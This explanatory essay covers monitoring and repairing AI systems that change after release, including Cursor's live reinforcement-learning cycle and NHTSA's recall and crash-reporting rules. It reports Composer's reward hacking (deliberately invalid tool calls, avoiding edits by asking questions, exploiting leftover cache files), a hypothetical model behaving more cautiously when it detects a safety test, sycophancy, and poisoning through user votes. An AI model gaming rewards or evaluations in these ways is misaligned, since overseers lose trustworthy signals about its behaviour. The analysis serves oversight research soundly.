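# Monitoring and patching AI systems that keep changing after release

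## Why a test done before release goes out of date

Post-release monitoring of AI means watching an AI system once people are using it, and finding and correcting its faults. Companies test their AI systems before release, and governments, customers and outside researchers rely on the results. But a test result describes the system as it was on the day of the test. Many AI systems change afterwards, a few of them several times a day, and a change can undo a safety property that the testers had confirmed. Two older practices deal with a similar problem. Car regulators make manufacturers correct defects in vehicles already on the road, and software companies run beta tests, in which a limited group of users tries a new version before everyone gets it.

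### The parts of a system that can change

Most of these systems are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text or, through other software, takes actions on a computer. Its responses depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* describes the weights as containing the model's knowledge. In the first and largest stage of training, software feeds the model a vast amount of text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this later stage. At any point, engineers can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, to test, release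 or go back to.

A frontier model's weights normally don't change after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praising a chatbot for a good answer doesn't alter them. When Anthropic's Claude seems to remember a user, it is retrieving notes from a separate database. A model can also learn a new task from a few examples within a conversation, but it doesn't retain what it learned for the next one.

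An AI system can change after release even if its weights stay fixed, because its stored notes change. *Context Scaling* (2026) describes how an instruction hidden in a web page or a tool's output can enter the text a model is working from, pass into a summary or a saved memory, and carry an error from one session to the next. Repeated changes of this kind can make the system refuse different things than it did when it was tested.

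The system also includes the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), which the model receives before each conversation, and the filters that screen requests and answers. Filters can send a request to a different model as well as block it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it routed cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, as Last Week in AI (2026) reported in *5 new models, 9 misalignment incidents, some Dots*. A customer using one named product may therefore get an answer from any of three models, and adjusting the filter can change which one answers. Connected tools are another part of the system, and the provider, the company that develops and supplies the system, may not control them at all. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run computer networks,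 warns that tools can change, disappear or start to behave differently, sometimes quietly.

Finally, users can change what a system is able to do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, point out that people keep finding ways to get more out of an unchanged model by letting it compute for longer, giving it data the developer never had, or wrapping it in a "scaffold", a program that calls the model repeatedly and connects it to tools. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a language model joined to a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Several outside teams have since built similar systems. Developers try to anticipate these uses in testing but cannot foresee all of them, so a test can go out of date even when nobody has changed the product.

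Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, observe that current rules apply mainly to the model, while many changes after release are made to the system around it. Testing the bare checkpoint covers only one component of what is released, so it is sensible to follow *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), which recommends testing the configuration that will go into use, including its memory, tool policies and workflows.

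### Frozen, replaced, or learning in use

A model's weights can follow one of three patterns after release. The first is a frozen model, which keeps the same weights for as long as it is in service. For example, if a hospital downloads a model and runs it on its own machines for two years without changing it, the weights in use are still the ones that were tested.

Most commercial services update their model in discrete versions. The provider gathers feedback, trains a new checkpoint offline, tests it and replaces the old one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes this cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and notes that much depends on the freeze, which gives evaluators a fixed model to test that is supposedly the same one users get. Their findings apply until the provider replaces that model.

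In the third case, which researchers call continual learning, the model learns during use. Its weights change in response to what users do, with no separate training period or pause for testing.

The initiative illustrates the difference with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, has limited ability to exploit known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default, so it passes. After release, its weights update whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Six months later, CodeBot may have become better at breaking into software because security researchers discussed vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons and it learned from those conversations. Its refusals may also have weakened. Most people who push back on a refusal are honest professionals or annoyed developers, and they are usually pleased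 when the model gives way, so updating it towards user satisfaction trains it to do so. The initiative adds, more tentatively, that CodeBot might come to recognise the formal, systematic style of a safety test and behave more cautiously there than elsewhere. These changes can happen without an attacker, and they make the original test results less reliable over time, which the initiative describes as the evaluation having a "half-life".

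Continuous testing is the natural remedy, but a model that learns from all its interactions also learns from the tests, and may get better at passing them without getting safer. Such a model is also harder to repair than a system that only stores notes. An operator can delete a harmful document from a database, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

CodeBot is a thought experiment, and the initiative offers no measurements of how fast any of this would happen. Experiments with ordinary fine-tuning do show, however, that refusals can erode. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites findings that training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour, and *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a set of maths problems that broke a model's guardrails. This is surprising because safety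 depends on only a few directions in a model with billions of weights, and one would expect training on arithmetic to miss them. The same paper proves that degradation is unavoidable when three properties of the model and the task coincide. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that if one round of fine-tuning does damage, further rounds will compound it.

An engineer chose the data in these training runs, so the results don't give a rate of erosion for a product that learns from live customers. Two of the three works also propose ways to limit the damage. The results do establish that further training normally causes erosion when nobody guards against it, which makes the CodeBot story plausible.

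*In-Cell Learning* (2026), which develops a way for a released model to keep learning, identifies the main drawback as "loss of certification" rather than computing time. A released model accumulates benchmark reports, safety reviews and integration tests, all of which apply to one exact set of weights.

### What learning in use would do to rules and liability

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that legal thresholds and audits can go out of date if a model keeps learning after release. Some AI laws, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, apply to models based partly on the computing power used to train them, which is a rough measure of what a model can do. That measure becomes less accurate if the model gains abilities as people use it. An audit before sale can go out of date in the same way. It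 might find that a model is little help in building a biological weapon, but a pharmaceutical company or university laboratory might then use the model in a way that slowly adds the missing knowledge.

Liability also becomes harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance trade, and an insurance agent who uses the product for some time unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally against clients. The agent caused the harm but is the person least able to foresee it. At present, the people who understand a model best are usually also the people who shape it, which makes AI companies an obvious target for regulation. If models learned during use, people with much less expertise would shape them too. This would also create problems for the main alternative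 to model-based rules, regulating the companies' conduct, because important changes would happen after the developer's work was done.

How far this goes depends on whether users share one model or each have their own, and the two essays differ on this. CodeBot appears to be a single shared model that learns from everyone. Its provider still holds the only copy and could monitor it, stop it or restore an older checkpoint, so responsibility need not be spread very widely. Wilf-Townsend is mostly thinking of a separate copy for each user, which would mean at least as many models as users. That would be much harder to regulate, and inspecting all those personal copies would raise privacy problems. Part of the insurance problem exists even without continual learning, because companies already retrain other companies' models for particular trades, and it can be unclear who is responsible for the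 result.

### Whether any leading model learns this way yet

Both essays said that no general-purpose frontier model learned in use when they were written. As far as public evidence shows, that was still true in early December 2026. Goemans and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wrote in June that the current generation of language models was "largely static". They attributed this to catastrophic forgetting, a model's tendency to lose old knowledge when it learns something new. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a newsletter issue from around the summer of 2026, counts more than 20 start-ups built around some form of continual learning. It says that systems that save memories and revise their own instructions, often with a person approving the change, are already arriving. Routinely updating the weights is harder, it says, because businesses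 first want answers about poisoned data, forgetting, auditing and rollback.

The nearest thing to a counter-example is Grok. In February 2026 Elon Musk announced a version with a "rapid-learning" design. Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026) reported a promise of weekly improvements based on use and feedback, though it is a vendor's blog post and so a weak source. Weekly improvements are frequent new versions, which belong to the second case. Narrower products are updated even more often. Cursor, a coding-assistant company, was already updating its Tab model several times a day when Wilf-Townsend wrote.

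Research is ahead of products. In November 2026 a team led by Jiajun Fan showed that a 27-billion-parameter model could examine its own graded answers to maths problems, identify what distinguished the ones it failed to finish, and use that to edit its own weights. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports a gain of 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems the model had not seen. The model was learning from graded exercises, not from customers. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, but Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes this as a goal.

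### Whether frequent updates already cause the same problem

Even if leading models do not learn in use, a provider that ships new versions often enough can make old tests nearly as useless as continual learning would. Cursor has reached a five-hour release cycle with another of its models. At that rate, an outside evaluation lasting two weeks would finish about 67 versions behind.

Less frequent updates also cause trouble when outsiders cannot tell that a company has replaced a model. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. All nine give their models dated or numbered identifiers, and seven publish quantitative safety results, but only two publish a central list showing which dated version a general name such as "gpt-5" currently refers to. None published enough for an outsider to match an answer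 from the live service to the evaluation of the model that produced it. For example, customers have been able to use the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, but it has referred to several versions of the model in that time. DeepSeek's changelog did record a model change, so a careful customer could have known. The study covers only public information, and the companies may well keep better records internally, but a hospital or regulator has to rely on the public ones.

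Unauthorised changes can also make a test out of date. xAI blamed some of Grok's offensive outputs on employees who had modified the chatbot without code review, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*.

Discrete versions still have two advantages. Testers have a fixed model between releases, which they can question as often as they like without teaching it anything, and somebody has to decide to release each version. A continually learning model could share the first advantage. The initiative is right that such a model has no natural boundary between versions, but its provider could create one by saving a checkpoint every hour and treating each as a version. *Thomson* (2026), on the continued training of large models for institutions that want control over their own AI, says that an evaluation must then establish what has changed since the starting checkpoint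 as well as how good the final model is. That requirement makes sense for both a weekly release and CodeBot. In practice, a test goes out of date when the system changes faster than anyone can test it or when nobody outside can tell that it has changed, and both already happen.

### From a fault to a confirmed repair

Suppose that in its fifth month CodeBot gives a stranger working attack code that the original version would have refused to write. Its provider first needs a record of what produced the answer. *Context Scaling* calls for incident records that trace a harmful decision to the retrieved passage, tool output, memory entry, policy change or model update that came before it. Next, somebody has to detect the fault, ideally through the provider's own checks and before the stranger uses the code. The provider may then have to report it to a regulator, or to deployers who have built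 CodeBot into their own products and could be passing the fault on to their customers.

The next step is to repair the fault, which might mean deleting a memory, tightening a filter, restoring an earlier checkpoint or retraining the model. Each of these is an update that can break something that used to work, so someone with the authority to refuse it must approve it. Finally, the provider has to confirm that the fault is gone from every copy still in use, including those that deployers run on their own machines.

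## How a system is retrained on its own users' behaviour

Cursor, which makes a coding model called Composer, is one of the few companies to have explained how it retrains a released model on its customers' reactions. A programmer describes a task, and Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code. Most of its training takes place before release, in simulated coding sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* why Cursor added training on live use. Engineers can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully but are much worse at simulating the programmer, so a model trained only in simulation encounters unfamiliar behaviour when real people start using it.

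### Five hours from one checkpoint to the next

The method is reinforcement learning, in which software gives each of a model's actions a numerical reward and adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Composer's rewards are based on how customers respond to the current checkpoint. Code in the Cursor editor records these responses, and other software turns billions of tokens (fragments of text that models read and write) of this activity into rewards. The training software uses the rewards to update all the weights, producing a new checkpoint. Cursor then runs its test suites to look for regressions, which are things that work worse than before. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint through Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses a model for the user. The whole process takes about five hours.

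One of the test suites is CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that CursorBench scores whether the code works, as well as code quality, efficiency and the model's behaviour during a session. Jackson and colleagues mention no test of whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. Earlier safety results can't replace such a test, because Cursor built Composer 2 by putting Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, through two further phases of training. Anything Moonshot found about Kimi's safety applies to the weights before that training.

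Cursor measured the effect of live training on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. The retrained model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses came 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, the company measured them itself, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The tests also measured only speed and user approval, so a version that wrote less secure code could have scored just as well.

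### Why the releases have to come so quickly

Cursor first used the technique on Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of its reward. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing the suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. This is above zero only when p is more than 25%, so a model trained to maximise the reward will show nothing when p is lower. The real formula also accounts for the suggestion's length and for jumps to other places in the code.

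The Tab model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement was that they had fewer unwelcome ones to dismiss.

Cursor estimates which change to the model's weights will raise the average reward, but the estimate is valid only when it is based on the current model's actions. After each update, Cursor therefore has to release the new checkpoint and see how users respond before it can calculate the next update. For Tab, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Requiring two weeks of outside testing before each release would in practice end this kind of training for Tab, because it would cut the number of updates from about a dozen a day to two a month.

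Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, present Tab as an example to follow. They argue that if a system can't be perfect but still receives a usable reward after release, it should never stop learning, because the world it works in keeps changing. For instance, programmers take up new libraries and bring code unlike anything in the training data. Their other commercial example is the taxi company Lyft. In 2021 it began matching drivers to riders with an algorithm that learned from the outcomes, which brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue. They accept that some systems have nothing left to learn, such as a program that has solved checkers. Their argument is persuasive when the reward is a good measure of what the system ought to do. Lyft can count completed rides, but a good measure for Composer turned out to be harder to write down.

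### Broken tool calls and too many questions

A model in training can get a higher reward without doing its job any better. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of it in Composer.

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing "tool calls", some of which are invalid. Cursor originally left the invalid calls out of the training data. On a task Composer was likely to fail, a valid attempt usually brought a negative reward, so training made valid attempts less common. An invalid call brought no reward, positive or negative, so training never discouraged it. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues call this deliberate, but the reward scheme is enough to explain it. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the invalid calls in the data and counting them as failures. The post doesn't explain how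 anyone noticed the problem.

In the other, subtler case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wanted to encourage questions about ambiguous requests, since programmers often want them, but nothing in the reward formula would eventually make asking another question a bad choice. Without a change, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring, and its engineers changed the formula to stabilise the rate.

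In both cases Composer could avoid a penalty by not doing the work. Tab can also avoid a penalty by making no suggestion, which earns zero reward. That is useful in Tab because its users didn't ask for a suggestion, whereas Composer's users asked for something.

### What users would miss, and what they would reward

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training has a protection that simulated training lacks. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real people are trying to get work done and won't put up with cheating, so each attempted exploit "essentially becomes a bug report". *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives this some support, reporting that people's reactions contain information that language models miss when they act as judges.

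However, Cursor's own examples only weakly support the claim. In one, real users ran into the broken tool calls, but Cursor's software discarded the evidence. In the other, real users received the unnecessary questions, but any irritation they felt was not enough to reverse the incentive. Engineers discovered the falling edit rate by monitoring it. As Jackson and colleagues openly state, the argument also depends on the reward being one that "truly captures what users want", which it fails to do when an exploit succeeds.

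Even a reward that captured users' wishes perfectly would miss some harms. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the edit works but contains a security hole, the programmer keeps it and the model earns a good reward. Someone may find the hole months later, when Cursor could have released hundreds of newer checkpoints. The published training cycle has no step for connecting that discovery to the edit that caused it.

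Users would reward other harms. Someone who wants malware is pleased to get it, and the victims send Cursor no feedback. People may also reward a model for telling them that a bad design is good. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree with people, as a risk of learning from user feedback, and cites OpenAI's disclosure of the problem that year.

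Some exploits produce working code, which gives a user no reason to complain. Cursor trained its next model, Composer 2.5, partly on simulated tasks in which software deletes a feature from a program and the model has to write it again. Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that in one task the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found these exploits with automated monitoring tools. No users took part in this training, so the cases don't refute the claim about live use, but a customer would probably have been satisfied with the finished code.

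The feedback also isn't representative of all users. Cursor doesn't train on data from customers who turn on its privacy mode. More than half of all users had it on, according to Cursor's security page, as quoted by a customer in the forum thread *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*. If businesses with sensitive code are the most likely to turn it on, which seems plausible, Composer gets less training data from the users who care most about security.

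Cursor expects its agents to take on longer tasks and users to return every few hours to judge a complete result. Their feedback should show more clearly whether the program works, but people who receive several hours' work at once will probably read less of it. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would bring Composer closer to the many separately trained copies that worry Wilf-Townsend.

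### Composer since the sale to SpaceX

It isn't clear how much of this still goes on. Cursor began training models with SpaceX's AI division in April 2026, and SpaceX's purchase of the company took effect on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. The product was renamed Grok Build at the end of November. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that it keeps Cursor's agent harness, the software that connects a model to files and tools. The same harness now runs SpaceX's separate terminal tool, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Customers can still choose models from Anthropic and Google. OpenAI had planned to withdraw its models on 12 November but has extended access without giving an end date.

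When Cursor announced that the sale was complete, it promised more computing power and cheaper models but didn't mention real-time training. It didn't mention it when announcing Composer 2.5 either. The five-hour cycle is therefore best read as what Cursor was doing in early 2026. Cursor planned to keep offering Composer 2.5 and to release more models of its size.

Cursor has described a slower use of the same material. According to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor helped train that model on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including users' interactions with coding agents. Grok 4.5 is also meant for finance and legal work, so programmers' behaviour now helps shape a model intended partly for people who don't code. The training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's code, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor has removed the snapshot from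 the training data for future models and is revising the benchmark. The mistake matters because the technical report had presented CursorBench as free of this problem, and Cursor was relying on the benchmark to decide whether a new Composer checkpoint was fit to release.

Users may also become less willing to share their data. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that an earlier version of the Grok Build terminal tool had been uploading people's files. One user said it had taken their password manager database and their SSH keys, which give access to other computers. Elon Musk promised to delete everything the tool had uploaded, and the company switched off data retention by default.

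### Two research systems from 2026

Cursor can turn reactions into rewards because its users accept, keep or reject edits, but many products get only text back, such as an error message. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Microsoft researchers designed for that situation. They collect records of a model at work, and the model reads them and writes a growing list of general lessons. Training then moves the lessons into the weights. A frozen copy of the model, with the lessons in its context, acts as the teacher, while the model in training answers without them. Training adjusts the weights to bring the model's predictions at each token closer to the teacher's. The improved model goes back into use, and the process repeats.

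Dong and colleagues tested this on two small puzzle games without telling the models the rules. In one, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, or weights, had to cross a three-by-three frozen lake with two holes. It succeeded 7.3% of the time at first, 23.8% with its lessons to read, and 31.1% after training on them. Lessons written by a larger model raised the final figure to only 22.7%. In the other game, which involves pushing a box to a target, training on lessons raised the success rate from 7.5% to 21.4%, while training on the raw records raised it only to 7.8%. These gains are substantial, although the puzzles are very different from customer service or programming. The lessons exist as readable text before they enter the weights, so a person overseeing such a system could check them at that stage, though the published method doesn't include such a check.

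*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that comes closer to learning continuously. The name stands for "continual learning as a service". A customer's software uses the model as usual, while a second process trains it on recent conversations and loads the new weights into the running service. The training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the original ones, so removing the adapter restores the original model. An automatic checker supplies the rewards. The system also stores recent conversations and trains on each one several times. In one series of tests, keeping each conversation available for longer improved performance up to a limit of 25 updates, beyond which training became unstable.

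In the test, an 8-billion-parameter model had to follow complicated rules in its system prompt while another model, which adapted as it went along, tried to make it break them. The attacker first cut the model's success rate from 54.3% to 27.2%. Adding examples of earlier attempts to the prompt didn't help, and the rate ended at 24.1%. Changing the weights raised it to between 43.9% and 75.2%, depending on the training algorithm. So learning during use can strengthen a safeguard as well as weaken it, at least when a program can check whether the model followed the rules, and nobody has such a program for most of what people ask chatbots to do.

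Unlike Cursor's cycle, neither research design includes a test stage between training and use. That is understandable in a prototype, but a company that used either design in a product would have to add a test stage.

Other researchers don't change the model's weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents that store what they learn from feedback as notes, which remained useful when the researchers gave them to a different model. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts this as continual learning too, so a company that advertises continual learning might not be changing its model's weights.

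### Catastrophic forgetting and the loss of refusals

A neural network keeps everything it has learned in the same set of weights. Training on a new task adjusts those weights to reduce errors on that task, without accounting for errors this may cause elsewhere, so old skills can deteriorate badly. McCloskey and Cohen described the problem in 1989, and it still affects large language models. The usual remedies are to mix old examples into the new training (called replay), to penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, or to train only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the network.

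It also helps if the model trains on its own answers. Dong and colleagues compared their method with one in which the model copied answers written by the teacher. Copying steadily lowered the model's score on a separate instruction-following test, while training on its own answers kept the score close to where it began. Cursor's models also learn from their own recent output, so they may forget less than models trained on others' examples.

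A model can lose some of its safety behaviour when it is trained on new data, even if that data is harmless. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found this again in two models of about 7 billion parameters, after training on maths, on judging the sentiment of sentences and on code. The loss was greater when some harmful examples were mixed in. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a finding by Ung and colleagues that a model loses more of its safety behaviour when it is trained on a task after safety training than before it. Training on users' behaviour always comes after safety training, so it carries this greater risk unless the provider keeps repeating the safety training.

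*Unforgotten Safety* treats the damage as a form of catastrophic forgetting, but newer evidence only partly fits that description. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a simple calculation on the model's internal activity can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after the model has become less likely to refuse them. The model still represents a request as harmful, but that representation is less likely to lead to a refusal. If the same is true of larger models, repairing them might take less retraining than the word "forgetting" suggests.

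Cursor's posts on Tab and Composer don't report how often either model refused harmful requests before and after retraining, so they don't show how large the effect is in a real product. Methods that prevent forgetting would solve only part of the problem. If users reward a model for giving in, as CodeBot's did, the reward itself discourages refusals, and replaying old coding tasks won't restore them.

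### When a user manipulates the feedback

A hostile user could steer the training on purpose. Hillel and colleagues studied an attacker who can write prompts and vote answers up or down, but can't write the answers and has no direct access to the training data. Companies have tended to regard such votes as low-risk because they assume that one person's votes are outweighed by everyone else's and that this kind of training affects tone more than knowledge.

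The researchers first tested an easier case by putting false examples directly into the training data. After training on 2,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned, a 7-billion-parameter model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open ones. Its score on a short general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. The researchers then showed that an ordinary user's prompts and votes could also plant false facts, fake financial news and insecure coding habits. A few hundred interactions were enough, and the changes appeared in conversations very different from those the attacker had used.

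It is uncertain how well this would work against a commercial service. The researchers trained only small models, and a large provider may filter its feedback or limit the influence of each account. Cursor's rewards come largely from what people do with code, so an attacker there would have to fake behaviour as well as votes. However, a service's size may protect it less than it appears to. Hillel and colleagues cite work which found that the success of poisoning depends on the number of bad examples, not their share of the total. The poisoned model would probably pass a test suite that measures only general ability. To catch the change, the provider would have to compare checkpoints on the specific behaviour the attacker had altered, without knowing in advance which one that was.

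## What car regulators require after a vehicle is sold

Cursor decides for itself which faults to look for in a new checkpoint, when to fix them and how much to tell anyone, but a car maker has much less freedom. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in cars it has already sold must report it to the government, write to the owners and fix the cars free of charge. If the company misses a defect or keeps quiet about it, the government can investigate and order a recall. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, enforces these duties under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966.

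Duties after a sale matter more in the US than in Europe because no American official approves a car before it goes on sale. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, contrasts European "type approval", in which an authority tests and approves a vehicle first, with the American system, in which makers certify their own vehicles. The American system is the closer match for AI companies, which also mostly decide for themselves when a product is ready.

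### From a complaint to a recall

Much of what NHTSA knows about possible defects comes from manufacturers. Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000, after Firestone tyre failures on Ford Explorers had killed many people. It requires manufacturers to send NHTSA "early warning" data every quarter. Larger manufacturers report claims of death and injury, and counts of warranty repairs, customer complaints and technical reports from dealers. An analyst can see from these counts that brake complaints about one model are rising, though not usually why.

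Owners can also complain to NHTSA directly, online or by phone, and the agency publishes the complaints with personal details removed. Anyone may petition for an investigation, and NHTSA must grant or refuse the petition within 120 days.

If NHTSA's defect investigators see a pattern, they open a preliminary evaluation. They write to the maker to demand records, including production numbers, known complaints and crashes, and any changes to the suspect part. If the maker's answers don't settle the matter, NHTSA opens an engineering analysis, in which it may inspect and test vehicles itself. It can then ask for a recall. If the maker refuses, NHTSA can publish an initial decision, hold a public meeting and finally order the recall. The maker can challenge that order in court. Few cases get that far, because makers usually agree to a recall earlier.

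Once a carmaker itself decides that a safety defect exists, it must tell NHTSA within five working days and normally has another 60 days to write to owners. The remedy can be a repair, a replacement or a refund, and it is free for 15 years after the vehicle's first sale.

In 1975, a federal appeals court set the main test for what counts as a defect, in a case about General Motors pickup trucks whose wheels collapsed. Many owners had loaded the trucks with heavy camper bodies, and General Motors blamed the overloading. The court held that a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation, including misuse the maker could have foreseen. Under a similar rule for AI, a model would be defective if common jailbreaks (prompts written to get round its refusals) worked too often, even though the people using them were breaking the provider's terms. The parallel is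 imperfect because an owner who overloads a truck is careless while a jailbreaker may be malicious, but both kinds of misuse are foreseeable.

Carmakers can now fix many software faults with an over-the-air update instead of a visit to the dealer, but an update that corrects a safety defect is still legally a recall. In 2021, NHTSA was investigating crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, had hit stationary emergency vehicles. During the investigation, Tesla sent its cars an update that helped Autopilot recognise emergency lights, but it did not file a recall. NHTSA wrote to Tesla that October to ask why, and reminded the company that it must file a recall notice when an update corrects a safety defect. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because their checks on whether drivers were paying attention were too weak, and it fixed them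 with an over-the-air update. Waymo also recalled its software after its robotaxis drove past stopped school buses.

The filing is useful even when the cars have already received the fix, because it leaves a public record of the fault, the vehicles affected, the remedy and the date the company learned of the problem. The AI companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied publish too little for an outsider to work out which model version gave a particular answer, let alone which fault an update was meant to correct.

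### The regulator and the accident investigator

A separate agency outside the Department of Transportation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. It examines every civil aviation accident in the country but only selected road crashes. For each, it determines a probable cause and issues recommendations, but it can't write rules, fine companies or order recalls. US law bars the use of its conclusions about cause in lawsuits for damages, so its investigators can look for the cause without deciding who pays.

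Investigation is split from regulation because a regulator that investigates a crash may have to judge its own work, such as whether its rules were too weak or it closed an earlier investigation too soon. The NTSB has no such stake. In its 2020 report on a fatal Tesla crash in Mountain View, California, it criticised the car, the driver and NHTSA's light supervision of driver-assistance systems. The drawback of this independence is that NHTSA may decline to follow the NTSB's advice.

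### The crash-reporting order for automated driving

Early-warning data turned out to be a poor way to monitor automated driving. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that manufacturers report a death only after someone outside the company has alleged a defect. The reports are quarterly and don't identify which cars have automated systems, and companies that only operate robotaxis don't have to file them. In 2021 the agency therefore issued a Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report certain crashes individually. It has amended the order three times, and the latest amendment took effect on 16 June 2025.

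The order now names 106 manufacturers, developers and operators, and covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, as in a robotaxi. A "Level 2" system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. A crash is reportable only if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The 30-second window prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the software handed control back to the driver just before impact.

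| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Within five days | No report |
| A lesser crash with property damage, if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car did the striking | By the 15th of the following month | No report |

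The five days start when the company receives notice of the crash. If the company learns something materially new, it must also send an update in the following month, but NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* doesn't require it to look for new information.

Before the 2025 amendment, a company had one day to report a death, a hospital trip or an injured pedestrian, and ten days to send an update. NHTSA says it relaxed these deadlines because companies had to keep staff on call at weekends and on holidays, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. It adds that most companies contacted it informally as soon as they learned of a serious crash. These reasons are sensible when a company is candid. The agency kept the monthly reports instead of making them quarterly, partly because over-the-air updates change the systems so quickly.

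In spring 2026 NHTSA asked for a three-year extension of the order. It received 14 comments on the plan, most of which were supportive but proposed changes, and decided to keep the order as it was. It expects about 9,574 reports a year, including about 445 updates, and estimates that companies spend two hours on each. An agency analyst can review most reports in about 15 minutes. Reporting costs the companies roughly $2.4 million a year in staff time, which is very little for an industry of this size. This figure is a useful comparison if AI companies object that individual incident reports would be too expensive.

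### Crashes a company doesn't know about

The order's weakness is that a maker has to report a crash only if it has "notice" of it. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports supports the extension but objects to this limit. It cites an NTSB investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford learned of a death in San Antonio two weeks afterwards from a social media post, and of the other crash, in Philadelphia, a month afterwards when NTSB investigators got in touch. Ford was already collecting telemetry to evaluate BlueCruise, but it hadn't designed the telemetry to send crash data.

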